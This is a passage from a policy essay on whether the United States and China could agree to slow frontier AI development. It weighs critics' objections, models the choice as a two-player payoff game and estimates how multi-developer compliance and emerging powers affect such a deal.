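Other American critics distrusted Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf favours regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself. Even if its fears are genuine, a leading company has an interest in rules that make it harder for rivals to catch up. Beijing makes much the same complaint about the United States.

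### Against slowing, or against second place?

Some of these objections would apply to any slowdown. If AI brings growth and better medicine, any delay postpones those benefits, and Chinese leaders have made innovation the first priority in their safety framework. People who think loss of control is unlikely or far away would gain little from waiting. Evidence of danger might persuade them, but better terms for China would not.

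Global Times objects to a slowdown that keeps China behind. Amodei gave this objection some support by writing that pacing would gain time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". An American columnist heard the same worry in Beijing shortly before the May summit, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). When the columnist mentioned American and Soviet coordination on nuclear weapons, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Pakistan, a member of WAICO, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

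A fairer offer could answer this objection. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to get a deal that slows both countries. They could be right about the bargaining, but the threat works only if Beijing believes Washington would drop it after a deal. Amodei's plan gives Beijing no reason to believe that, because the export controls would continue.

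Guo's "fearmongering" comment could belong to either group. Leicht and Singer think China's refusal probably reflects its rivalry with America and could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Their explanation seems likely, because Guo was replying to a proposal that combined slower development with tighter controls on China. Nobody knows how Beijing would respond if an American government offered slower development without tighter controls.

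### A two-player example

A simple game shows why the terms matter. Suppose the United States and China must each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. In each pair of invented payoffs below, the first is America's and the second is China's. T is the payoff for racing while the other side slows.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
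| **United States races** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a government thinks the other will slow with probability p, slowing gives it an average payoff of 3p and racing gives it Tp + (1 − p). When T is 2, slowing is better if

3p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/2

A government that puts the chance at 60% should slow, since it can expect 1.8 from slowing and 1.6 from racing. At 40% it should race. Two governments that both prefer a slowdown could still end up racing because neither trusts the other.

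When T is 4, slowing would be better only if 3p were greater than 3p + 1, which is impossible. Each side does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3 by slowing. Trust doesn't help here, because a government certain that the other would slow would get its highest payoff, 4, by racing.

Inspection could make slowing worthwhile for a government that trusted the other side enough, even if inspectors missed some violations. Suppose a government that cheats is caught with probability d, and the other side then races too, so the cheating government gets 1 instead of 4. Cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average, which falls to 2 when d is two-thirds.

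A deal that locks in the American lead lowers China's payoff when both countries slow. Suppose that payoff is only 1, because China stays in second place, and T, its payoff from racing alone, is 2, no higher than before. Slowing now gives China p on average, while racing gives it p + 1, so China should race whatever the value of p.

### Which statements fit which case

Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" fits the case where the payoff for racing alone is 4. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes similar statements from two defence contractors. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either America or its adversaries would own AI, and Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that the country that adopts the technology fastest in war "wins". Both companies won large Pentagon contracts, so they had a financial reason to describe AI this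 way.

Chinese officials don't usually say in public that the winner will take everything. Guo's remark that vicious competition serves nobody and Cui's call for cooperation both fit the case where racing alone is worth 2. Global Times and the columnist's Chinese counterpart were describing the deal that gives China only 1. But public statements are weak evidence of what a government would do, and Beijing might talk about cooperation while hoping to win.

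Amodei fits the case where T is 2, because he wants to slow down if China does too and inspectors can verify it. But he also thinks slowing alone would be dangerous. If the payoff for slowing alone were −1 instead of 0, the United States would need to be more than two-thirds sure that China would slow too before it slowed. Altman seems less tempted to race. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already slowed its development and that Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

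The main reason to doubt the payoff of 4 for racing alone is that the winner might lose control of what it builds. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, argues that if racing might kill everyone, the United States could be better off pursuing global limits. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by assuming the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide everything else.

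If a win in the example is worth 4 and losing control is worth −10, a one-in-seven chance of losing control cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. For comparison, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. An accident would also hurt the side that had slowed, so a full calculation would change the other payoffs too.

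But both governments would have to believe in the danger. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) argues that China needs to become properly scared of AI. There are some signs of this. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that AI agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns, and in November the Party's main theory journal warned about an intelligence explosion. Neither the concern about agents nor the journal's warning has led China to call for slower development.

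### How many developers must comply?

A real slowdown would involve more than two players. If five developers each comply with probability 0.8, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five comply is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

With ten developers, the chance that all comply falls to about 11%. For an 80% chance that all five comply, each would have to be about 96% likely to comply. Full compliance matters because, in Leicht and Singer's view, almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer broke away.

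But the companies' decisions would not be independent, because one company's defection would give the others a reason to follow. This makes a voluntary agreement more fragile than it looks. Governments can counter this by binding all their companies at once. If Washington and Beijing were the only parties and each had an 80% chance of complying, there would be a 64% chance that both did. An agreement between two governments is therefore more promising than one between five companies, provided each government can enforce it at home.

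A post on the blog of AI Impacts, an American research group, asks why the few people running the leading companies can't simply agree to pause, and whether any of them has tried to call China's leader. That is a fair question for executives who say they are trapped in a race, but a promise between them would not bind their successors or a rival that wanted to take the lead.

In *America First*, mtslive argues that only the United States can produce frontier models and asks whether it could slow down without a partner. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from.

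America's lead limits how much time this could gain. If China is six months behind and keeps its present speed while America goes half as fast, China catches up after 12 months, when America has delayed its own progress by only six months. The delay would be longer if Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, or if American companies have much better unreleased models. But Amodei's extra year or two would probably require China's participation.

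### Which emerging powers a first agreement needs

China is the only emerging power that must join a first agreement as a developer, because the others are too far behind to overtake a slower frontier within a year or two. Requiring them all to sign would add parties that could delay or break the agreement, and would do little to reduce the danger at first.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are different because companies could use their data centres to avoid a limit at home. The two Gulf states would have to let inspectors in, but they would not have to help negotiate the limit. The same would apply to Malaysia, Brazil or Indonesia if companies built large enough clusters there.

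The list is this short only if the limit is set near the frontier. The much lower limit that Scher and colleagues propose would affect Sarvam and Sberbank, so India and Russia would have to be involved from the start. If America and China are the only countries to pause, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years. An agreement meant to last longer would need more members, and the two governments would have to start recruiting them well before that developer caught up.

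Open weights could shorten that time. If a Chinese or American company published the weights of a model just below the limit, a developer in India or Russia could train it further. A first agreement could leave those countries out only if it also barred companies from publishing such weights.
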